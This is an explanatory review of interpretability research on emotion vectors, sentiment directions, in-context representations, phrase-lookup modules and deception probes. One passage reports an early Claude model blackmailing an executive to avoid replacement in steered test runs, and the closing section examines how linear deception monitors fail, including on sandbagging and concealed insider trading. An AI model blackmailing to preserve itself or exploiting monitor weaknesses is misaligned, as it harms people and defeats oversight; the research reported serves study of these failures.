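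The low readings in early layers are harder to interpret. Early activations depend heavily on the current word, so an emotion vector built from them may mostly reflect the vocabulary of the stories and could miss an emotion that the model already represents in another direction. This is less of a concern from the early-middle layers onwards, where the similarities among the 171 vectors were stable.

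### The colon after "Assistant"

Each prompt ends with the word "Assistant" and a colon. The colon is the same token every time, so any difference in its vector between prompts has to come from the earlier text. The colon is also the last token before the model's reply, so its vector can show what the model is about to write.

Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the emotion expected in the reply. In one, the user mentions weeks of chest pain but is sure it's nothing to worry about. The emotion readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon. The team then let the model write 20 tokens and averaged the emotion readings over them. This average had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings at the colon and 0.59 with those at the full stop. Squaring these correlations shows that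 the colon readings account for about 76% of the variance in the reply's readings, and the full stop readings for about 35%.

Part of the 0.87 correlation may still come from a default. The "loving" reading increased at the colon for all eight prompts, so the words that introduce the assistant's turn may produce a high "loving" reading whatever the user has written. If the team pooled all the emotions in one correlation, a colon that always has a high "loving" reading and a low "angry" one would match most replies without any information from the prompt. Subtracting each emotion's average over the eight prompts before calculating the correlation would remove this effect.

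The dose test avoids the problem because it compares the same emotion at the same token. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that as the dose increases to dangerous levels, the "afraid" reading at the colon rises and the "calm" reading falls.

The team also steered the model with the emotion vectors. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the residual stream's average length, raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%. Steering with these vectors therefore changes the model's behaviour, but the team steered throughout the task, so the result doesn't show how much the reading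 at any one position matters.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage. According to Anthropic, when Claude writes a story, for example, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to tracking Claude's own response at the end. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that represents a speaker's emotion at every token, even where the emotion has no bearing on the text.

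One experiment used generated dialogues that begin by describing a character's emotional state. The character then expresses the emotion, hides it, or does something unrelated, such as writing a story or discussing other people. A linear probe predicted the emotion from the model's activations during that character's turns. With 15 emotions to choose from, guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On dialogues held out from training, the probe was right 38.6% of the time when the character talked about a neutral topic, and between 71% and 83% in the other four conditions.

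However, the probe failed on ordinary documents. Its readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The team concluded that the probe may have learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. For instance, every dialogue starts with a description of the emotion, and attention could carry information from that description to later tokens. Most natural text has no such description.

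This doesn't rule out a lasting state, because the model could represent one in a way that a linear probe can't detect. The model could also leave the information at earlier positions and retrieve it through attention when it is relevant. The pronoun test fits the second possibility, since a person's emotion reappears when the text mentions that person again.

A low "sad" reading during the assistant's reply also doesn't rule out that the model is representing the user's sadness. It could still be representing it in a different direction, because the vectors for the current speaker's emotion are almost at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotion. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant, and dialogues between characters with generic names gave very similar vectors.

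Claude's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic can't check these results on the same model. They can't run "happy" on its own to measure its default, or patch individual heads to find which ones bring in the word "not". The layer comparisons also use few templates, and the vectors come from stories the model wrote itself. Results from open models are therefore a useful check, though they cover simpler features.

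### Sentiment at commas and full stops

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) derived a direction for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia from adjectives in short, artificial film reviews. In GPT-2 Small's first layer, the most extreme token readings along this direction already matched GPT-4's sentiment labels 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method used to calculate the direction. Much of this agreement probably reflects the words' default sentiment.

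Negation changed the default in later layers, as it did with Claude's emotion vectors. In 27 examples such as "Don't doubt it", the reading at the negated word usually changed sign between layers 1 and 10, whereas Claude's readings only dropped to near zero. This difference makes sense because the opposite of negative sentiment is positive sentiment, but a person who isn't happy could have any of several other emotions.

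Tigges and colleagues also found that models gather sentiment at punctuation. They gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which, for example, John hates parties and another character loves them. The model had to predict how one of the characters would feel about an invitation. The researchers replaced the information that attention reads from chosen positions with the corresponding information from a story with the preferences reversed, and kept the attention weights fixed.

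| Positions changed | Change in preference for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Phrase and comma | −75% |
| Phrase only | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The comma is the same token after "hates parties" and "loves parties", so its information about the preference must have come from the phrase before it. The model relied on punctuation more when the preference was further away. Changing the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase when no extra text followed the preference, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

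The team found the same behaviour in real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, so commas accounted for nearly half of the loss. The colon after "Assistant" may have a similar role in Claude, as a token with no emotional meaning of its own where the model collects information that it uses soon after.

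A single sentiment direction leaves out much of what changes between a positive and a negative text. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in eight styles, such as formal or child-friendly. They subtracted the negative version's vector from the positive version's and averaged the differences to get a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, this direction closely matched the average difference for new events, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975.

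For an individual pair of texts, however, the shared direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. The researchers could still identify the style from the remainder more accurately than with shuffled labels, so the remainder also contained information about the style. Some of it must also reflect the different words in the two texts.

The shared direction accounted for more of the difference at the last token than in an average over all tokens (30% versus 17% in Gemma). Most of the examples Du and colleagues print end in a full stop. If most of their other texts do too, the last token is usually the same in both versions, and its sentiment has to come from context. The higher share would then fit the earlier finding that sentiment gathers at punctuation, although having the same token in both versions also removes some irrelevant differences in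 wording, which could also raise the share.

### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

In the experiments on emotion and sentiment, context changes how a familiar concept applies. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether context can also give a word a role unrelated to its usual meaning in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid, then generated a long sequence by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour above, below, left or right. Llama-3.1-8B received only this sequence, so it had to infer the grid's connections from the order of the words.

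The researchers averaged each word's vectors over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation (principal components). With enough context, the plot at layer 26 of 32 resembled the grid. In another experiment, they arranged words in a ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other at layer 26, as they were on the ring.

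To measure how well the vectors match such an arrangement, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This energy is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. The amount of context needed for this improvement grew roughly as a power law in the size of the grid.

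A later blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the 4×4 result in the same model. After about 1,000 tokens, the model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90, and the grid was clearly visible after 1,400 tokens. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of change in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2. For 4×4 grids, the vectors matched the grid best after 100 to 850 tokens, depending on the model and the prompt format. More context didn't always help, and in some cases the structure formed early and then deteriorated.

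In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), longer context also helped with a larger, 6×6 grid. Early in the sequence, the model gave neighbours and non-neighbours similar scores as candidates for the next word, and the scores diverged only later.

The old meaning can remain alongside the new one. Language models normally arrange the days of the week in a ring that follows the calendar. Park and colleagues put the days in a different order on a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar order, and the third and fourth showed the new ring. Once it had enough context, the model predicted valid neighbours well, even though the calendar order accounted for more of the variation in its vectors than the new one did. The usual similarity between "apple" and "orange"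 may also remain at layer 26, in components that a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

### Learning a map or copying neighbours

Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the structure of the grid, reorganises its vectors to match, and can then predict valid words. A simpler method would be to copy. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, then "bird" is always a valid word after "apple". They considered this possibility and calculated how often a model with perfect recall would have seen the relevant word before. If each of $n$ words is equally likely at every position, the probability that a given word has appeared in $l$ tokens is

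$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

For 16 words, the formula already gives about 96% after 50 tokens. In tests with a 25-word grid and a 50-word ring, the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which the formula doesn't predict. But this mismatch only rules out a model that copies perfectly after one example. A model that copies unreliably at first and improves with repetition could also take hundreds of tokens. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task on smaller models, treats such baselines more cautiously, as only markers of when copying becomes possible.

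The blog post argues that the model does copy, using an induction circuit. In such a circuit, previous-token heads bring information about each token to the position after it. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. To test this explanation, the post set the outputs of selected heads to zero:

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the plot |
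|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Preserved |
| 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | 0.85 | Not reported |

Removing the induction heads leaves the grid in place but makes accuracy collapse, so the geometry alone is not enough to produce good predictions. Removing the previous-token heads damages both the grid and accuracy, as we would expect if these heads create the grid as a by-product of copying.

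The proposed mechanism for the pattern is simple. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours on the grid, so a previous-token head mixes a neighbour's vector into the one for "apple". Averaged over many occurrences, this gives roughly

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The post applied this step once to 16 random vectors, and their plot changed from a shapeless cloud into a grid. For two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, each with four neighbours, the expected cosine similarity rises from about 0 to 0.4, although the original vectors had nothing in common.

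Individual vectors in Llama also fit this account. For example, the vector at "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for whichever word came before it, "plane" or "egg".

Park and colleagues have some evidence that the model uses the geometry. They changed the current word's vector so that its first two principal components matched those of a different word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. This doesn't decide between the explanations, because making "apple" resemble "sand" could also cause the induction heads to attend to what had followed "sand".

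The mixing account has trouble explaining the timing. Previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. The blog post acknowledges that it can't fully explain this delay. A shortage of examples to average probably isn't the cause. Park and colleagues ran a separate sequence from each starting word, so a 4×4 grid and a 50-token window would give about 50 vectors per word.

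Lepori and colleagues found that models often can't use the new arrangement for other tasks. The models reliably continued the sequence with a valid word when it was part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards. The vectors matched the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, the models saw the sequence followed by examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two steps below it. Accuracy on the 4×4 grid was only about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The words' vectors also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the original sequence. Neighbour mixing could explain this, because a word in the examples no longer has to follow one of its neighbours.

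A truncation test could help show how much of the new geometry depends on long context. The test would run the model on only a start marker and two neighbouring words, such as "plane math", repeat this for every pair of neighbours, and average the vectors for each second word. If these averages form a grid, the pattern comes from two-token phrases, and the model doesn't need to have learned the arrangement. If the grid appears only after hundreds of tokens, the model must be using the longer sequence.

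## Models with larger or emptier token stores

Researchers have trained language models that store far more about tokens and phrases than usual, which can be used to test whether stored meaning is useful. They have also trained models whose token vectors contain no meaning, to which the same tasks can be given to test whether stored meaning is necessary.

### How Engram looks up phrases

Engram, a module developed at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, adds tables of short phrases to a language model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary models use early layers to gradually rebuild fixed phrases, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and that a lookup could supply the result directly.

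Engram first merges tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a space before it. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, it then uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. At "Wales", for example, the keys are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

About 99,000 merged tokens could form almost 10 billion pairs and nearly a quadrillion triples, far too many for a table with one row each. Engram therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that turn a key into a row number. If $g_{t,n}$ is the key of length $n$ at position $t$, hash function $k$ retrieves the row

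$$e_{t,n,k} = E_{n,k}\big[\varphi_{n,k}(g_{t,n})\big]$$

Different phrases can share a row. The main model has eight hash functions for each key length, each with its own table, so two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in all of them. Engram joins the 16 retrieved rows into one vector $e_t$. Training sets the values in the rows, but which rows are retrieved depends only on the tokens, so $e_t$ is phrase-default by construction.

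The next step brings in context. Engram compares $e_t$ with the residual stream vector $h_t$ to calculate a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$W_K$ is a trained matrix, $d$ is the number of entries in $h_t$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. Ignoring RMSNorm's trained weights, the expression in brackets is $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine between the two vectors. With $d = 2560$, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of about 0.93, 0 gives 0.5, and −0.05 gives 0.07.

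Engram then adds the gated vector to the residual stream, before the layer's attention block:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t + c_t$$

$W_V$ is another trained matrix, and $c_t$ is a small correction computed from the gated vectors at this position and a few earlier ones. Removing this correction made the model only slightly worse.

### What the gate can suppress

The gate lets the model suppress a stored default that doesn't fit the context. An ordinary model has no such gate on its embedding table, so later layers have to override the default, as with "happy" in "I'm not happy".

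Removing the gate was one of the three changes that hurt Engram most. Cheng and colleagues plotted gate values over sample texts and found high values at the ends of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way". The main model has eight gates per token because it uses Engram in two layers and has four parallel residual streams. The plots show only the gates whose values matched such phrases most closely, and the team could not interpret some of the others.

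These plots show the gate opening for familiar phrases, but they don't show it closing when a familiar phrase has an unusual meaning. The gate's benefit in the ablation could also come partly from filtering out hash collisions, where the retrieved row belongs to a different phrase. A better test would put "the Milky Way" in a text about galaxies and in one about chocolate bars, then compare the gate values at "Way". Even a gate that passes this test couldn't keep one stored feature while dropping another, because it scales the whole retrieved vector.

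### Gains at a fixed size

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, to make room for 5.7 billion parameters of phrase tables.

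| Test | MoE | Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The tables raised scores on TriviaQA and PopQA less than on reasoning and programming. We would expect the opposite if the tables helped mainly by storing more facts. The team attributes the pattern they found to lookups freeing the layers for other work.

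They similarly argue that attention no longer has to gather the pieces of common phrases and can focus on distant text. To test this, they trained both models further on long texts, using an earlier Engram checkpoint whose loss matched the finished MoE model's. When the models had to retrieve several items from a long text, accuracy was 97.0% with Engram and 84.2% without it. But Engram did slightly worse at finding a single item (97.6% against 100%).

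Lookup can replace only some of the computation. Smaller models performed best when the tables held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. When the tables held about 60%, the model was no better than one with experts alone.

### Do the early layers do less phrase building?

Cheng and colleagues offer two kinds of layer-by-layer evidence that Engram reduces the work the early layers have to do. First, they multiplied each layer's vector by the model's output table, as if the model ended there, and compared the resulting predictions with the final ones. Engram's intermediate predictions were closer to its final ones, especially in the early layers.

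This result could occur even if the early layers still built phrases exactly as before. A table with two- and three-token keys can store which token usually comes next, and adding that information would move the vector towards the final prediction.

The second comparison used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers agree on which inputs have similar vectors. The inputs were the last tokens of named entities. For each Engram layer $j$, the team found the five most similar layers of the MoE model and averaged their numbers, weighted by the similarity $S_{ij}$:

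$$a_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} S_{ij}\, i}{\sum_{i \in I_j} S_{ij}}$$

Here $I_j$ is the set of those five layers. Engram's layer 5 matched about layer 12 of the MoE model. The method is biased upwards in the lowest layers, because the first five layer numbers already average 3, but this can't explain a match at layer 12.

So the vectors at the ends of names seem to reach a later stage of processing sooner. To test whether the lookup replaces phrase building, a researcher could block early attention from "Wales" to "Princess" and "of" in both models. If the tables supply the phrase, features of the full title should still appear at "Wales" in the Engram model but not in the other model.

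The team also switched off the tables in the finished model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The team acknowledges that some of the damage may be general disruption, because the model had never trained without the tables.

Even if all of it comes from missing facts, the result doesn't show that a model needs phrase tables to store them. The MoE model had none and scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the intact Engram model. Training with a table can make a model rely on it for information the model could otherwise have stored in its layers.

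### Does it matter where the table goes?

The table should relieve the early layers only if it is placed early in the model. In a 12-layer model with a single Engram module, Cheng and colleagues got the best results at layer 2, and the benefit shrank as they moved the module deeper. Layer 1 was slightly worse. At layer 1, no attention has run yet, so the gate can compare the stored phrase only with the current token.

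The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models got a different result with a similar module. The Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, inserted n-gram tables of the same total size at different depths:

| Position of the table | Loss | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
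| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

A table at layer 25 comes too late to help the early layers build phrases, yet it worked almost as well as one at layer 2. The layer 25 table may help in another way, for example by supplying likely next tokens, so the layer 2 table could still be relieving the early layers of phrase building. But a gain from adding a table isn't enough to show that early phrase building was the bottleneck. The team chose layer 2 for the final model partly for speed, because the system can fetch the table's rows from ordinary memory while layer 1 is running.

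The model without a table also had fewer parameters in this comparison. When the Qwen team removed experts to keep the total size constant, giving 25% of the parameters to the tables lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197, but test scores did not clearly improve. MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.7, and MATH rose from 46.0 to 46.6.

Larger tables didn't reliably help either. The team kept the experts unchanged and increased the n-gram vocabulary from 20 to 200 times the size of the token vocabulary. The loss fell steadily from 1.553 to 1.526, and scores rose from 71.8 to 74.9 on a Chinese exam test but fell from 37.4 to 35.3 on MATH. Storing more phrases can improve next-token prediction without making the model better at most tasks.

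### Looking up vectors instead of tokens

Engram always retrieves the same rows for the same phrase. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead builds its lookup keys from the model's internal vectors. It multiplies the vector at each position by a trained matrix and records each resulting number as 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each group of four bits forms a symbol with 16 possible values, so a vector of 1,024 numbers becomes 256 symbols.

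For each of the 256 places in this list, Lngram looks up the symbols from the last two or three positions. With $a_t$ as the symbol at position $t$, the row number within that place's part of the table is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} a_{t-n+1+i}\; 16^{\,i}$$

If the last three symbols are 3, 0 and 7, the row number is 3 + 0 × 16 + 7 × 256 = 1,795. Three symbols have 4,096 possible combinations, so each gets its own row and the module doesn't need hashing. A gate like Engram's then scales the result.

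The vectors stored in Lngram aren't necessarily defaults for particular phrases, because the lookup can depend on context. One of the two modules is in layer 12, where the vector at "table" already contains information from the passage, so the word could retrieve different rows in a furniture catalogue and in a statistics textbook. Different words with similar vectors could also retrieve some of the same rows.

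An MoE model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 35 billion tokens, averaged 51.5% on five tests, compared with 52.3% with Engram and 52.9% with Lngram. The MMLU scores were all between 24% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the gain on that test is weak evidence of greater knowledge. The models with tables also used about 40 million more parameters per token.

To address that difference, Zheng and colleagues removed one of the Lngram model's 24 layers, leaving it with fewer parameters than the MoE model, both in total and per token. It still averaged 52.1%, though it trailed the MoE model on two of the five tests. The lookup can therefore roughly make up for one layer at this scale. The CKA comparison gave a similar estimate: many of the Lngram model's middle layers resembled MoE layers two or three layers deeper.

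The advantage may shrink with more training. Four of the tests also appear in a comparison of 2-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens. On these four, Lngram's average gain over the MoE model fell from about 1.5 points to 0.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that with longer training, the ordinary model learns more of the local patterns in its own weights.

This could help explain why the Qwen team found no clear gain at a fixed size. They used 300 training tokens per active parameter, while the main Engram comparison used about 69. However, Cheng and colleagues report that a larger Engram model's lead over the MoE model in training loss was still growing towards the end of training. The two studies' models also differ in other ways, so only a longer version of the same comparison could settle this.

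### Token vectors that change with every text

In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) removed stored token meaning altogether. Their model gives each token a random vector that stays the same within a text but changes in the next, and it uses the same vectors for its output. The token "table" therefore has no lasting vector that could store the fact that a table is furniture.

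Such a model has to give the same probability to any two texts with the same pattern of repeated symbols. If $\pi$ is any one-to-one replacement of tokens by other tokens, then

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p\big(\pi(x_1), \ldots, \pi(x_n)\big)$$

With letters as tokens, for example, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are equally probable. The model can still predict English by working out which symbol stands for which letter, as a person would solve a substitution cipher. Huang and colleagues show that the ideal prediction combines ordinary language modelling with a guess at the cipher key:

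$$p'(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\pi} p\big(\pi^{-1}(x_{n+1}) \mid \pi^{-1}(x_{1:n})\big)\, P(\pi \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the text so far and $P(\pi \mid x_{1:n})$ is the probability of each key given that text.

The models had 150 million parameters and were trained on texts of 512 tokens. When the tokens were single characters, the model with random vectors had a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options it is choosing between) of 3.38 near the end of a text, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. This means the random vectors raised the loss by about 0.76 bits per character, even after 511 characters of context. The gap was much larger at the start of a text.

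Lacking stored meanings also hurt predictions more with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, because most of them appear once or not at all in a text of 512 tokens. The team proved that the ideal model's predictions approach those of an ordinary model as the text gets longer. But the length their proof requires grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary, so going from 128 characters to 32,000 tokens raises it about 250-fold. Without stored meanings, a model with a normal vocabulary would need extremely long texts to learn what most of its tokens mean.

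Later layers recover the missing information. The team froze the character model and trained a small network to identify the true letter from the final layer's vector. By the end of a text, the network's most common answer for each symbol over 100 positions recovered the cipher key with 99.6% precision. The input vector for "e" is different in every text, so the network couldn't have succeeded by memorising it. In an ordinary model, "this is the letter e" is about as clear a token-default feature as there could be, but here the model builds it from context.

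In one example, the team replaced every "b" in a passage with "z", so that a man was carrying a "zat". The model's predictions soon narrowed to "b", "h", "c" and "m", and it settled on "b" after words such as "zackward".

There is less evidence for word meanings. In one example passage, a model with the larger vocabulary correctly picked "coffee" as something to drink, although the word had appeared only once before. The passage was designed to be easy to decipher, with simple, repeated words.

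Random vectors also did better on tasks with arbitrary symbols. In one task, the model received a list of pairs, such as A→2 and C→4, and had to give the symbol that goes with C. With characters as tokens and the Pile as training text, the model with random vectors was 91.8% accurate, compared with 48.5% for the ordinary model. Stored meanings don't help with this task, and the model without them had practised working out symbols from context in every training text. Huang and colleagues still consider the method far too extreme for most practical uses.

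### Embeddings made from pictures of characters

A less drastic approach builds each token's vector without any information about meaning and keeps it frozen while the rest of the model trains. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, drew each token as an image, resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, and converted the pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers. These vectors clustered mainly by token length, whereas ordinary embeddings tend to place related words near each other.

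A model with 500 million parameters had nearly the same training loss with frozen embeddings as with ordinary ones. When Bochkov used images of random noise instead of characters, a smaller model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. The visual form of a token therefore seems to make training easier, perhaps because words such as "walk" and "walked" look alike and have related meanings.

Bochkov also reports that the frozen model scored much higher on MMLU, 22.29% against 11.37%, and suggests that ordinary embeddings work less well because they have to represent both form and meaning. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. A score of 11% suggests a problem with the format of the model's answers, so the difference isn't good evidence about reasoning.

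He concludes that meaning comes from the layers and isn't a property of the embeddings. This is different from showing that meaning comes from context, because the first MLP could still learn to turn the picture of "table" into a token-default "furniture" feature. A lexinvariant model can't do this:

| Model | Input vector for "table" | Can the model derive "furniture" from the token alone? |
|---|---|---|
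| Ordinary | Learned | Yes, from the embedding or an MLP |
| Frozen images | Fixed picture of the letters | Yes, through an MLP |
| Lexinvariant | New random vector in each text | No |

Bochkov plotted the input embeddings but didn't probe the layers, so he infers the structure in later layers from the fact that the model learns. A researcher could run "table", "chair" and "sofa" through the frozen model one at a time and look for a shared direction after the first MLP. If it appears, the model has built in its layers the kind of store that its embedding table lacks.

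### Evidence from models that are already trained

These results show that stored token meaning can be useful without being necessary. They are only indirect evidence about ordinary models, because each model learned to work with its unusual table during training. An ordinary model has little need to learn to identify letters from context, as a lexinvariant model must, because it already has embeddings for them. Similarly, a model that benefits from a phrase table may build phrases differently without one.

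Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, come closer to testing ordinary models, since their method needs no training. At each position, it averages the existing embeddings of the last $n$ tokens:

$$g_{t,n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} e_{t-k}$$

It then adds these averages to the residual stream in a few layers, weighting each by its cosine similarity with the current vector and leaving out any with a negative similarity. Across six Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, the average score on ten tests rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

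The averages also resembled the model's own vectors. The mean cosine similarities were 0.312 and 0.137 at the two layers of Qwen3-8B where the method adds them. They fell to 0.172 and 0.084 with averages taken from shuffled positions, and to nearly zero with random tokens. Qu and colleagues take this as a sign that the embedding table preserves information about local phrases.

The current token could explain much of this similarity, because its embedding is part of both the average and the residual stream. If two embeddings are equally long and at right angles, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. A vector that contained only the current token would therefore match the two-token average well, and shuffling the positions would remove that match. Leaving the current token out of the average would show whether the model's vectors also resemble the embeddings of the tokens before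 it. Adding only the current token's embedding, in the same layers and at the same strength, would show whether the improvement in test scores depends on phrases.

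## Probes for deception and harmful requests

Researchers also train probes as monitors to flag when a model deceives its user or receives a harmful request. A probe that responds to words such as "lie" or "bomb" would raise false alarms on texts that only mention lying or bombs, and miss deception or harmful requests phrased differently. High accuracy on examples like those used in training doesn't rule out that the probe relies on such words, because wording and behaviour are usually correlated in the training data.

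### Training on identical replies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained a linear probe for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The Apollo researchers told the model to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. In both cases they inserted the same factual statement as its reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", but left out the last five tokens so that the text ended before it was clear whether the statement was true. They then trained a linear classifier to tell which instruction the model had received.

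*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on very different material, including scenarios where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a test.

Because the reply is the same under both instructions, any difference at "whale" must come from the instruction. But attention could bring in the information that the word "deceptive" appeared earlier. The feature at "whale" would then be built from context but still be a response to a word. Keeping the current token fixed therefore doesn't rule out a probe that detects words elsewhere in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe partly depends on whether the scenario is related to deception.

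### False alarms on harmless text

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of the Apollo probes on harmless replies from Llama-3.3-70B. One probe was trained on the instruction pairs, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

| Harmless task | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% (instruction pairs), 96% (role-play) |
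| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing, translating | Below 36% |

The recital test is the most informative, because it reuses lies from the role-play data. In one example, an actor playing a student recites "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The probes usually raised an alarm although nobody was being deceived, but this doesn't show that they respond to single words. The line is false within the scene, and the prompt calls it a "fabricated excuse", so a probe for either false statements or talk of fabrication would also raise an alarm.

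Some of the low rates may make the probes look better than they are. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe readings over the whole reply. In their paraphrasing and translation examples, the model surrounds the false line with neutral comments, which would dilute the average. In their alien example, the reply correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to detect.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar problems in Gemma 2 9B with a probe trained on the same two instructions. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about software faults from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson and told to protect the company's reputation. Since the answer was honest, the probe was probably responding to the situation rather than to deception.

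### The instruction or the lie?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%, which suggests that the subject of the facts matters little. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but a new instruction changes the wording along with the intent, so the experiment can't show which one the probes detect.

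Probe performance also depends on how similar the test data is to the training data. Across ten deception datasets, the probe with the original instructions had AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

Jayabahu calculates how often the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree. Suppose every question appears once under each instruction, and the deceptive instruction always calls for a lie. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the labels agree on this share of examples:

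$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive, so the label for the instruction matched the label for whether the model lied on 78.5% of examples. Gemma 2 9B followed both instructions every time, which made the two labels identical, so a probe's accuracy on that data could not show which label it had learned.

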